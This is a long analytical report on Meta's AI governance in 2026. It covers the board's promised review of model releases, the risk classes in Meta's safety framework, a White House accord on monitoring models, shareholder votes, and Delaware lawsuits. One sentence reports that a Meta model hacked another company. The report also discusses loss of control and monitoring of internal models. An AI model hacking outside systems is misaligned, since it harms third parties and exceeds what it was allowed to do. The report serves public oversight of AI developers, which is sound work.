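Meta's directors can legally stop an AI release, but their committees' listed duties don't require them to examine one. On August 10, 2026, Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that Meta was changing its governance so that "our independent board of directors" can approve the company's safety criteria for model releases and review whether each release meets them.

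Zuckerberg's reason is that it would be bad for him, for Meta and for the world if he "or anyone else" were the sole decision-maker on how to deploy superintelligence. He says the chief executives of all the frontier labs have extensive authority over releases, as he does, and he urges the other labs to adopt something similar. But his position differs from theirs when a board disagrees with its chief executive, because he can replace directors who refuse him, unlike Sam Altman at OpenAI or Dario Amodei at Anthropic.

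Zuckerberg chairs the board, so "independent board" is a loose description. He doesn't say whether he would vote on the criteria himself or leave them to the independent directors. Axios shortens the phrase to Meta's "independent board", which a reader could take for the Oversight Board, a separate body that Meta set up in 2020 to decide whether particular posts should stay on its platforms. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on those posts but not its policy recommendations. Zuckerberg gives it no role in model releases.

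An AI version of the Oversight Board would have one advantage over Meta's directors, because Zuckerberg's votes would not decide who sat on it. But it would need powers that the Oversight Board lacks. Open weights can't be recalled after publication the way a deleted post can be restored weeks later, so the new body would have to see the test results for a model and rule on it before release.

### The criteria Meta already has

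Meta had published safety criteria well before the promise. In May 2024 it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges by AI companies. In February 2025 it published its Frontier AI Framework, which it applied to forthcoming models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available. On April 8, 2026, it replaced that framework with a longer one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

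The new framework covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. The section on loss of control is new, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta defines loss of control as people losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, with no feasible way to regain it. Meta also began publishing a safety report with its frontier releases, starting with Muse Spark.

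Under the framework, Meta's staff and outside experts first work out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe. They then test the model, usually before adding safeguards, and place it in one of three classes:

| Risk class | What puts a model there | What Meta commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not contribute substantially to any of the catastrophic scenarios | Deployment can go ahead |
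| High | Deploying it could contribute substantially to one | Deploy only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Developing it further could contribute substantially to one, or deploying it would make one possible and no safeguard is adequate | Continue development only if the catastrophic risk is within acceptable levels; deploy only if safeguards bring it down to moderate |

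Meta now calls its approach to critical models "Develop with Mitigations". A 2025 Tom's Guide headline described the same class of models quite differently: *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*. The practical difference may be small, since Meta still says it will halt work on a critical model until it has tested the safeguards. But someone has to decide which risks are "acceptable", and that decision depends on judgment as much as measurement.

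The same is true of the numerical thresholds. A model stays in the lowest class for the main hacking risks if it solves fewer than 75% of simple exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each exercise. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and holds back that deployment until it has run harder tests, such as breaking into a network of several machines without setting off standard alarms.

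For biological weapons, Meta gives an example of a standard for a model above the moderate class. On a test called BioTIER, the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when someone uses known tricks to get around its safeguards. A model could therefore give unsafe answers up to 60% of the time when these tricks are used and still meet the standard. Meta says it may demand more where the danger is greater, and it also uses other evidence.

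If directors approve the criteria, they might be deciding on figures like this one. They could ask why it is 40% and not 90%, and how much delay or how many refusals of legitimate scientific questions a higher figure would cause. Or they might approve a page of general principles and leave the numbers to management, which would give them much less influence. Zuckerberg doesn't say which he has in mind.

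### Who decides under the framework

The framework gives the main decisions to Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer, and the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises. They assign a model's risk class before safeguards are applied. After reviewing the risk that remains, one of them can ask for more tests, demand more safeguards or approve deployment. Under one passage, either officer can approve deployment, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval. Zuckerberg, as chief executive, can overrule both.

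Under the framework, the board oversees "product and regulatory compliance". The framework dates from four months before Zuckerberg's promise, so it doesn't settle what the directors may do now, but it does show how much would have to change. Wang is in charge of both building Meta's models and judging whether they are safe to release, so a board that relied on his assessment would be using his evidence to check his own decision.

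Employee complaints would not give the directors a second source of information, either. Meta says it is developing a procedure for employees to report confidentially if they think it is breaking the framework. All reports will go to the internal governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Meta promises to protect employees from retaliation, but the framework doesn't send their reports to the board, even when the complaint is about one of those two officers.

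Zuckerberg wrote in September that Meta's AI lab was already working with independent experts and critics in various fields, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). They may well catch mistakes that the lab's own staff miss. How much they help the directors depends largely on whether they can take a concern straight to the board or only to the lab that invited them.

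### Reviewing a release and stopping it

The board's promised power over criteria is fairly clear. If management needs the board's approval before using a set of criteria, the directors can reject a weak one. The board's power over individual releases is less clear, because Zuckerberg promises a review but does not say whether it comes before the release or what happens if a model fails.

Some coverage described a larger role for the board than he did. According to a Greek summary on Reporter.gr, the board would decide whether new models meet the criteria. Even that would amount to a veto only if a model that failed could not be released.

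Suppose Meta's staff finish testing a model on Monday and want to publish its weights on Friday. If the directors must agree first, a majority can hold the model back by asking for another test. If they instead review the release at their next scheduled meeting, they may find a serious mistake after thousands of people have downloaded the weights. They could still tighten the criteria for the next model, but they couldn't recall the copies already downloaded.

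A vote before release would be valuable even though the board already has the legal power to intervene. Management would have to bring the evidence to directors, who could ask for more time as an ordinary part of the process instead of having to start a confrontation.

The time for a board review would still be short. Reporter.gr says the Trump administration is setting up a voluntary 30-day government review of new models, and that Zuckerberg objected that 30 days is a significant period given how fast AI is moving. He would prefer labs to give the government intermediate versions of a model during training, so that officials can start work early. He does not propose this for Meta's directors, but it would also suit them, or experts working for them, and would answer the objection that a board review must slow everything down.

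### Models that Meta publishes and models that it keeps

On a plain reading, the promise covers open weights, because publishing a model's weights is a release. Prior approval matters most for these releases. Under the framework, Meta tests an open model against attackers who can retrain it, because they may be able to remove its safeguards altogether. Directors would learn little about such a model from the BioTIER figures unless the tests included retrained copies.

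On the day it promised the board review, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model that can run on a personal computer. Axios reported that Meta would also publish the weights of a version of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Axios covered the promise and the release in the same article, but didn't say that the directors had reviewed Muse Glimmer.

The promise does not clearly cover models that Meta uses internally and never releases. This is a large gap by Zuckerberg's reasoning, since he thinks human control of AI is most at risk when labs keep powerful models for themselves. He also expects labs to let AI systems work on improving themselves, and says labs should watch those systems closely for harmful behavior. A board that reviews only releases would have no regular occasion to ask how Meta uses or monitors its internal models.

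The framework goes further than the promise on internal use. Meta accepts that loss of control can happen with any deployment, including an internal one, and that capabilities could emerge faster than its staff can evaluate them. It commits to regularly assessing the catastrophic risks of internal use and to giving the authorities a summary "as appropriate". The framework does not require Meta to send these assessments to the board, though directors could ask for them.

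Harm can also occur without a new release. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company days before the essay appeared. The article mentions no role for the board in Meta's response.

### The White House accord

Seven weeks after the promise, Meta accepted a broader commitment to board oversight. Zuckerberg signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with President Trump and the leaders of Google, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

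Each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and behavior during training and deployment, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, and to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the last commitment, under which each company will designate "an independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the people running the controls, receive reports from them and from the auditors, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

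This would correct two weaknesses in Zuckerberg's promise. Because the accord covers training, the committee could look into a model that Meta had no plans to release. The directors would also hear from an outside evaluator, so they would not have to rely on Wang's account. If that evaluator reported a serious fault a week before a launch, a committee with a duty to see it fixed would have good reason to demand a delay.

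However, the accord does not expressly let the committee approve safety criteria or forbid a release, so it does not replace the August promise. It is also voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing. Meta could choose a demanding evaluator with full access to its models, or one that confirms that the company followed its own procedures. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that turning the commitments into law may later make sense.

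Meta would not need new directors to set up the committee. It could give the work to the audit and privacy committee, which already oversees generative AI. But that committee also supervises the accounts and the privacy program, so a separate committee with its own technical advisers might give the work more attention.

### What Meta had done by December

The day after the signing, Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as a "significant positive step". In November, Wang wrote that he was proud of the work "Mark and I" had done to put safety first, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He cited the months-long delay of Muse and Meta's leading part in the accord. In the passages TheWrap quotes, he did not name a board committee, an auditor or any release that the directors had reviewed. In September, Zuckerberg had also presented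 the delay as the company's own choice while defending its record, according to Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

Meta does not appear to have announced any board-approved criteria or the result of a board review by December 2026. It released Muse Wonder in October, so it had at least one important occasion to use the procedure. The directors may have examined that model privately. They may also have given a committee a written mandate that went unreported, since changes to committee charters seldom get press coverage.

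Meta's safety reports would be a natural place to look for evidence of the board's role, because the framework says each one should describe the internal process that led to a recommendation to deploy the model. If a report gave the dates on which the directors approved the criteria and reviewed the model, it would show that the procedure existed and whether the review came before the release. A report that also recorded a change the directors had insisted on would be better evidence of their independence.

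A written mandate would make the promise harder to abandon, though Zuckerberg could still undo it. His votes give him control of the directors and the bylaws, so a board resolution, a committee charter or a bylaw would give only weak protection. A provision in Meta's corporate charter would be stronger, because repealing it would take several steps and require disclosure.

Zuckerberg can revoke the commitment unless Meta gives an outsider the right to enforce it. OpenAI gave California such a right when it signed an agreement on its safety governance that it cannot end without the state's written consent. Zuckerberg has proposed nothing similar for Meta, and the White House accord gives no outsider that right. For now, the board's say over releases depends on Zuckerberg continuing to want it, or on directors who are willing to force him to remove them publicly.

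## What shareholder votes at Meta show

The annual meeting is the one regular chance Meta's shareholders have each year to tell its directors formally what they want. At the meeting on May 27, 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. Zuckerberg's votes defeated three, including a request for equal voting rights. The other seven, including every proposal on AI or child safety, would have failed even if he had not voted.

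### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American agency that supervises listed companies, lets a qualifying shareholder require a company to include a proposal in its proxy statement and on its voting form. The shareholder then does not have to prepare and distribute separate proxy materials, as Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) explains. The deadline for submitting these proposals for Meta's 2027 meeting is December 17, 2026.

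A shareholder proposal that passes is only a request, because the board manages the company and can decline it. Even a willing board could not grant equal voting rights by itself, because that requires a charter amendment, which Zuckerberg can block.

Companies can omit a shareholder proposal on procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, or on substantive ones, such as interference with ordinary business. Before the 2026 season, companies that wanted to omit a proposal usually asked SEC staff for a no-action letter, in which the staff would agree not to take enforcement action over the omission, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

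In November 2025 the staff stopped giving their views on nearly all such requests. Deloitte's *SEC Releases Statement Related to Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2025) reports that they cited limited time and resources after a long government shutdown. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion. The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026) ended that option in August 2026.

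*Tracking Shareholder Proposals and Company Exclusions* (Holt, Purcell and Zagoroff, 2026) reports that the number of exclusion notices fell by 48.5% and the number of proposals that went to a vote fell by only about 12.4%. Some observers had expected companies to strip unwelcome proposals from their ballots. *2026 No-Action and Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Season in Review* (Morrison, 2026), which covers a season with different dates, gives a smaller drop in requests, from 355 to 227. Without the SEC's backing, a company that excluded a proposal risked a lawsuit. A federal court ordered the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club to include a New York pension fund's proposal on deforestation, although another judge let the insurer UnitedHealth leave one out.

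The SEC's retreat had more effect at Amazon than at Meta. Amazon tried to exclude seven proposals in 2026 and none of them reached a vote, whereas in 2025 SEC staff had agreed with only five of its twelve requests. Meta sought no exclusions in 2026, after two in 2025, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The retreat therefore kept no proposal off Meta's 2026 ballot. Meta also has little reason to risk a lawsuit by excluding a proposal, because its founder can defeat any proposal in a vote.

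On September 16, 2026, the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, which it now thinks exceeds its legal authority. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) would leave state law and each company's charter and bylaws to determine whether the company had to include shareholder proposals in its proxy materials. Zuckerberg can rewrite Meta's bylaws alone, so unless Delaware law required Meta to include proposals, he could decide whether other shareholders had a right to have theirs included. They could still raise a proposal at the meeting, but would generally have to send out their own proxy materials to win votes.

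### What the proposals asked for

The National Legal and Policy Center proposed that Meta report each year on the risks, to the public as well as to the company, of using outside data unethically or improperly to build and run AI. Meta's board called the proposal unnecessary.

Mercy Investment Services and two other investors asked the board to oversee an assessment of Meta's AI chatbots. They objected that Meta uses people's conversations with the chatbots to personalize advertising and content, and that people cannot fully opt out. The board answered that Meta had told users about the practice and lets them adjust the ads they see. It also said Meta does not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to choose ads.

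In a third AI proposal, the shareholder advocacy group As You Sow and several religious investors asked how Meta would meet its climate commitments while building data centers for AI. The board cited contracts for more than 30 gigawatts of clean energy and Meta's existing sustainability reports.

The child-safety proposal came from a group that included Catholic orders and pension funds, and from Proxy Impact, which represents investors in shareholder campaigns. They wanted a report on whether Meta could link senior executives' pay to improvements in child safety. The board replied that its compensation committee was best placed to design pay, and that bonuses already reflect progress on "societal issues". Such a link would not affect Zuckerberg, who receives no bonus or stock awards.

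The board responded to the call for equal votes by repeating its argument about long-term focus and adding that "various studies" had found no harm to performance from unequal votes. It did not name the studies, though research by Cremers and colleagues gives this answer some support.

None of the ten proposals addressed how Meta tests a model for dangerous capabilities, when it should publish a model's weights, or who should approve a release. The results measure investors' views on privacy, energy, pay and voting rights, so they are only indirect evidence of how shareholders would vote on the safety of a frontier model.

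### Counting the votes without Zuckerberg

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the total votes for and against each proposal but does not separate out Zuckerberg's. The outside vote, meaning the result without him, can be estimated by subtracting his 3,418,879,127 votes from the "against" total. For the report on AI data use, the calculation is:

503,719,383 ÷ (503,719,383 + 4,446,931,952 − 3,418,879,127) = 32.9%

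The last column of the table below keeps Zuckerberg's shares in the count but gives them one vote each.

| Proposal | Official support | Outside vote | Support if every share had one vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual vote on executive pay | 27.1% | 87.3% | 71% |
| Equal votes for all shares | 26.5% | 85.2% | 70% |
| Voting results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% | 53% |
| Report on AI data use | 10.2% | 32.9% | 27% |
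| Report on climate commitments and AI's energy use | 6.9% | 22.3% | 18% |
| Report on antisemitism and online hate | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17% |
| Assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% | 17% |
| Report on human rights in conflict areas | 4.2% | 13.6% | 11% |
| Child safety in executive pay | 3.4% | 11.1% | 9% |
| Report on hiring with H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers | 0.2% | 0.8% | Under 1% |

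The calculation assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. *Meta AGM Results*, a newsletter post on the meeting, makes the same assumption and gets the same figures for outside shareholders. Meta does not disclose how he voted, but the totals strongly support the assumption. All but 70,224 Class B shares were present at the meeting, so nearly all of his were. On the proposal for equal votes, 3.65 billion votes were cast against, and everyone else had only about 1.55 billion votes, so at least 2.1 billion of the votes against must have been his.

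If Zuckerberg cast any votes for a proposal, its true outside support was lower than the table shows. The AI proposals would therefore have failed without his votes even if the assumption is wrong. The finding about equal votes does depend on the assumption, but it would be wrong only if he had cast more than 500 million votes for giving up his own control.

Low turnout does not explain the support for equal votes either. About 30% of the outside votes were not cast for or against that proposal. Even if all of them had been cast against it, 60% of the outside votes would still have been in favor.

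One vote per share would have changed the outcome of only the three governance proposals. This makes it less likely that equal voting rights alone would make Meta more cautious about AI, at least with the shareholders it had in 2026.

### What investors think of the directors

Removing Zuckerberg's votes from the "for" total shows how much outside support each director had. John Elkann officially received 82.7% support, but only 44.6% of outside votes. He was the only nominee who did not win a majority of outside votes.

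Elkann would have kept his seat even without Zuckerberg's votes. Meta elects directors by plurality, so the nominees with the most votes fill the twelve seats. Shareholders can withhold support from a nominee but cannot vote against one. Because there were only twelve nominees, all of them were certain to win.

Poor attendance in 2025 may have cost Elkann some support, but Dana White also missed meetings, and his outside vote was 72.5%. Elkann's committee may matter more. The four members of the compensation, nominating and governance committee had the four lowest outside votes of all the nominees:

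| Committee member | Outside vote |
|---|---|
| John Elkann | 44.6% |
| Peggy Alford, chair | 56.3% |
| Drew Houston | 71.4% |
| Tony Xu | 71.7% |

The committee reviews Meta's share structure for the board and oversees executive pay, the subjects of the two most popular proposals. Investors who object to those policies often withhold support from the directors responsible. The voting pattern fits that explanation, though Meta's vote totals do not show why shareholders voted as they did.

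Zuckerberg received 79.4% of the outside vote. Together with the result of the vote on equal shares, this means that at least 64% of the outside votes were cast both for him as a director and for ending his extra votes. The investors who cast most of the outside votes wanted to keep him on the board but also to have the power to remove him.

### Why the AI proposals did worse

Large fund managers strongly influence the outside vote. BlackRock reported in 2024 that it could vote about 143 million Meta shares, and FMR, the parent of Fidelity, reported about 128 million in 2025. Together that is about 271 million shares, but only 229 million outside votes opposed the proposal for equal votes. If those holdings had not changed much by the meeting, the two managers cannot both have voted all their shares against it.

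Index funds buy shares in every company in a market index, so their managers vote at thousands of companies and use written guidelines to keep those votes consistent. A manager can apply the same rule on equal voting rights at every company, and Fidelity and Vanguard have both had guidelines against dual-class shares. A proposal on AI data is harder to judge by a general rule, because the manager has to decide whether Meta's existing disclosures are adequate and whether another report would help.

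The AI data proposal fell about 262 million votes short of half the outside vote. If BlackRock and FMR both opposed it, their support would have given it a bare majority of that vote. They could not have done the same for the chatbot or child-safety proposals. Zuckerberg's votes would still have defeated all three, but directors would have found a majority of the outside vote harder to dismiss.

Many funds also pay advisers such as Glass Lewis to recommend how to vote, and it is impossible to tell from the vote totals how much that advice, rather than the funds' own judgment, affected the result. Glass Lewis argues that investors are reluctant to override a board on AI unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible remedy. It cites a proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet, Google's parent company, formally responsible for AI, which received 3.7% support. Glass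 Lewis suggests that investors may have thought audit committees already had too much to do.

The results at Meta partly fit this account. The most popular AI proposal asked for a broad report on risk and left the remedy to management. Investors gave less support to the chatbot proposal, which concerned one practice, and less still to the one on executive pay, which many of them may regard as the board's job. But the child-safety proposal asked only for a report on whether the idea was feasible, so its wording does not seem demanding enough to explain a result of 11%.

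The sponsors' politics explain the results even less. The National Legal and Policy Center is conservative, and its AI proposal won more support than those from religious and environmental investors. Another conservative group, the National Center for Public Policy Research, filed the H-1B proposal, which got less than 1%. Some funds may still reject a proposal because of who filed it.

### Earlier votes and other companies

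Child-safety proposals at Meta had much more outside support in some earlier years than in 2026, when they would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes. According to Proxy Impact figures that Meta reproduces in its proxy statement, one proposal won 53.8% of the outside vote in 2023 and another won 59.1% in 2024. On those figures, Zuckerberg's votes defeated both proposals.

Support also fell sharply for the proposal on antisemitism and online hate. The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, and JLens, an investment adviser, calculate in their *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) that a similar proposal won more than 46% of the outside vote in 2025. A year later the figure was 21%. The request had barely changed, so its wording is unlikely to be the main cause. Investors at other companies have also become less willing to support environmental and social proposals, and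 Holt and colleagues mention a growing backlash against investing with such goals in mind.

The governance proposals kept their support. NorthStar puts outside support for equal votes at 88% in 2025, close to the 85% in 2026. The official vote for publishing results by share class rose to 20.1% in 2026, from 17.1% in an earlier vote recorded in PRI's *Disclosure of voting results based on class of shares at Meta*. The official vote for the proposal on AI data barely changed, from 9.9% in 2025 to 10.2% in 2026.

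Alphabet is a close comparison because its founders held 52.9% of the votes at its 2026 meeting. A proposal there to give all shares equal votes received 31.2%. If the founders voted all their shares against it, at least 66% of the outside votes were in favor. The proposal on AI data received 12.3% at Alphabet, slightly more than at Meta. As at Meta, founder votes defeated the equal-vote proposal, while most outside investors probably did not support the one on AI data.

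Amazon's results help check the outside-vote calculation because no one there has ten-vote shares. A proposal at Amazon on AI, data centers and climate goals received 18.4% of the vote, while a similar one at Meta received 22.3% of the outside vote. Investors at the two companies seem to hold similar views on the subject, and the proposal at Amazon failed even without a founder's extra votes against it.

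Glass Lewis calculates that average official support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The decline may partly reflect which proposals were on the ballot, since the 2026 average includes one for a workers' advisory council on AI at Amazon that received almost no votes.

### Whether losing proposals changed Meta

A shareholder proposal can change a company without passing. Directors who expect an embarrassing vote may offer something to get the proposal withdrawn, and a large minority vote can persuade them that a complaint is serious. After an investor sued over an excluded proposal, Axon, the maker of Tasers, agreed to publish details of its political spending every year.

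Meta's directors have less reason to bargain, because Zuckerberg can guarantee that a shareholder proposal fails. They do hear from investors. In its latest round of governance discussions, Meta says it met more than 50 shareholders, who together held about 40% of its shares. The subjects included AI and youth safety. Meta does not name any decision it changed as a result.

The Anti-Defamation League and JLens describe in more detail what followed one strong result. They sought talks with Meta from June 2025, just after their proposal had won nearly half of the outside vote. They say Meta left important questions unanswered and did not commit to meaningful policy changes. They were campaigning for a second vote when they wrote this, so they had a reason to stress what they had not obtained. They made their case in a type of notice that shareholders can file without asking for anyone's proxy.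 The SEC (2026) has proposed abolishing these notices, so investors may soon lose this way of making their case.

The vote on equal shares may have influenced the board. Directors asked Zuckerberg for the sunset clauses within weeks of the May meeting, and he refused. But they were already negotiating with him over the Class C stock, and the published history of the talks does not link the request to the vote.

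Two of the popular proposals would not have reduced Zuckerberg's power. Meta could hold a vote on executive pay every year, or publish vote results by share class, without amending its charter or removing any of his votes. The board rejected both. It defended holding the pay vote every three years by saying that shareholders had approved that schedule in 2025, but that result included Zuckerberg's votes. Under that schedule, the next vote on pay is in 2028.

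## What Delaware courts can and cannot review

A shareholder who loses a vote at Meta can still sue in Delaware, where Zuckerberg's voting majority doesn't decide the outcome. Lawsuits have twice stopped or delayed plans that would have protected his control, but no Delaware judge has held Meta's directors liable for a harmful product. Judges look closely at decisions that personally benefit a controller, but they leave most other business decisions alone, including lawful ones that put outsiders at risk.

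### How a shareholder gets to court

A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder must ask the directors to act before suing, or show that asking would be futile, as Fortune (2024) explains in its account of a suit against Meta. Delaware's Supreme Court set the present test for futility in a case about Facebook, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). The judge considers, for each director, whether she

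- gained a significant personal benefit from the alleged wrong,
- faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or
- lacks independence from someone in either position.

The suit can go ahead if at least one of these is true of at least half the board. The shareholder has to meet this test with specific facts before she can question witnesses or demand the company's emails, and many derivative suits fail at this stage.

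Shareholders do not have to pass the test when a decision harms them directly, for instance by weakening their voting rights. They can then bring a class action for all affected shareholders, who receive any damages. Both suits over Meta's non-voting Class C stock were class actions of this kind.

### Two standards of review

Delaware judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in the outcome. Unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, the decision stands as long as it had some rational purpose, even if it lost billions. Courts defer to directors partly because judges are not experts in chips or advertising and see a decision only after it has gone wrong. Directors would also refuse many worthwhile risks if they had to pay for every failure themselves.

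Judges apply a much stricter test, called entire fairness, when a controller takes a benefit that other shareholders do not share. The defendants must then prove that both the process and the price were fair. A controller can avoid this test by having independent people approve the deal, and Delaware relaxed the conditions for that approval in 2025.

The stricter test covers only some of the private benefits that worry Bebchuk and Kastiel. A right to sell stock without losing control is easy to identify as a personal benefit. It is much harder to prove that a wish to lead the AI race, or to be remembered for it, creates a conflict of interest, because Zuckerberg can say he expects the same project to make money for all shareholders.

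### The first Class C plan

In April 2016, Facebook announced its first plan for non-voting stock. Each voting share would have become one voting share and two non-voting ones, so that Zuckerberg could sell stock to fund his philanthropy without losing control. Shareholders sued two days after the announcement, claiming that the board committee that approved the plan "did not bargain hard" with him, according to Fortune (2016).

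Court documents supported the complaint. BloombergQuint's *Facebook Scraps New Share Class in Rare Win for Investors* (2017) reports that while Andreessen sat on the committee that was supposed to represent other shareholders, he passed Zuckerberg information about its progress and concerns.

Facebook dropped the plan on September 22, 2017, days before a trial where Zuckerberg was due to testify. He said he would instead sell 35 million to 75 million ordinary shares over 18 months, according to Dow Jones Newswires' *Facebook Abandons Plans to Change Share Structure, Avoiding Lawsuit* (2017). The shareholders had asked only for the plan to end. Their lawyer called the result "a total victory", according to Wealth Professional's *Facebook has backed down from a controversial issue*.

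Facebook had spent more than $20 million on its defense and paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then brought the *United Food* suit to recover that money from the directors. The fund lost because it had not asked the board to sue and could not show that asking would have been futile. The charter protects directors from damages for carelessness, so an allegation that they had negotiated badly did not put them at serious risk of liability. The earlier litigation had stopped the plan, but no judge decided whether the plan was fair.

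### The oversight duty

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. This oversight duty comes from a 1996 Delaware ruling about Caremark, a health-care company, and Delaware's Supreme Court adopted it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A successful claim has three parts:

1. The directors either made no real attempt to set up a system for informing the board about legal compliance and the company's central risks, or had such a system and ignored its warnings.
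2. They acted in bad faith, meaning that they knew they were neglecting their duty.
3. Their failure caused the company a loss.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is an example of a board without an oversight system. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold contaminated products that killed three people. Its managers had food-safety procedures, but the board had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the suit proceed because food safety was the central compliance risk for a company that made only ice cream.

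A claim that directors ignored warnings usually needs specific evidence, such as a regulator's letter or an internal report that reached them. The court in *Caremark* called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Bad faith is the hardest part to prove. A weak oversight system or a slow response may be careless, but a director who tries to oversee the company and does it badly has not breached this duty.

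### The privacy suit

Shareholders brought an oversight claim against Facebook's leaders after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy acquired data on millions of users. Karen Sbriglio filed the first complaint on April 25, 2018, according to PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for $190 million over privacy failures*. The shareholders accused the directors of failing to make Facebook obey a 2012 privacy agreement with the FTC. They also said the board had agreed to the agency's $5 billion penalty in 2019 to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied the claims.

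The trial began on July 16, 2025, and was Delaware's first on an oversight claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). An expert for the shareholders described "gaps and weaknesses" in Facebook's privacy policies but avoided saying whether the company had broken the 2012 agreement, according to Reporter.gr's *Συμβιβασμός Ζούκερμπεργκ και στελεχών της Meta για αγωγή 8 δισ. δολαρίων*. Jeffrey Zients, a former director, testified that protecting Zuckerberg was not the board's reason for accepting the FTC penalty. The two sides settled before the second day, when Andreessen was due to appear. Zuckerberg was due to appear the following Monday.

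Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that insurers will pay the $190 million settlement and that shareholders had originally sought at least $7 billion. Meta therefore recovers less than 3% of what the shareholders sought, before legal fees. Their lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of the settlement, or $57 million, which would leave the company about $133 million.

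The defendants also agreed to policy changes on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblower protection, as Board Stewardship's *Mark Zuckerberg & Former Meta Directors Reach USD 190 Million Privacy Deal* reports. The whistleblower terms could matter for AI, since employees are often the first to know about a dangerous test result. But Meta's AI framework still doesn't require their complaints to reach the board.

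The court approved the settlement in April 2026. Zuckerberg did not have to pay any of it himself, so the money probably did little to deter him. The prospect of testifying may have mattered more, since both this case and the first Class C case ended within days of his scheduled appearance. Because the case settled, no judge decided what the oversight duty had required of Facebook's directors.

### Harm to investors' other holdings

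James McRitchie, a shareholder activist, sued Meta's directors in 2022, arguing that they owed duties to shareholders as owners of their whole portfolios and that harm outside Meta should therefore count. Most investors own shares in many companies, so a product that enriches Meta at the economy's expense can leave them poorer. For example, if a Meta product adds $1 billion to Meta's value but costs all other listed companies $5 billion, an investor who owns 1% of every listed company gains $10 million on Meta and loses $50 million on the others.

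McRitchie's complaint blamed Meta's platforms for harms including mental health problems among young users, human trafficking and incitement to violence. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed it in April 2024. He ruled that Delaware directors owe duties to shareholders "as investors in that corporation", according to Morris James' *Chancery Rejects Breach of Fiduciary Duty Claim Based On Diversified Investor Model*. Laster wrote that McRitchie had "not made a persuasive case for change", according to ABC News' *Judge dismisses Meta shareholder lawsuit claiming that directors' obligations extend beyond company*.

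The ruling still allows directors to consider harm to the outside world. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) points out that the business judgment rule protects directors who choose to do so. Meta's board could hold back a profitable model because it feared a disaster that would damage the company in the long run. The article also notes that Laster described ways a company could bind its directors to the interests of diversified investors. At Meta, a charter amendment to do this would need Zuckerberg's votes.

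### Suits over young users and AI

In 2023 the Employees' Retirement System of Rhode Island and other investors brought a derivative suit over sex trafficking and child exploitation on Meta's platforms. The defendants in their *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2023) include Zuckerberg and six people who are still directors: Alford, Andreessen, Houston, Killefer, Kimmitt and Xu.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the investors had not first gone to the board and were speculating about future losses. The investors answered that the directors could not fairly judge claims against themselves. They also said the company had already lost money through falls in its share price and "massive legal defense costs". It is unclear whether the case is still pending.

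A federal suit instead claimed that Meta's proxy statement had misled investors about child safety. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed it in October 2024 because the plaintiff had not shown that the alleged omissions cost shareholders money, according to Reuters' *Meta Platforms defeats shareholder lawsuit over child safety claims* (2024).

As of December 2026, shareholders do not appear to have sued Meta's directors over its AI chatbots. In May, the plaintiffs' law firm Berger Montague (2026) announced an investigation into whether the board had neglected privacy and the way Meta trains its AI. Law firms publish such notices to find clients, so this one is not evidence of wrongdoing.

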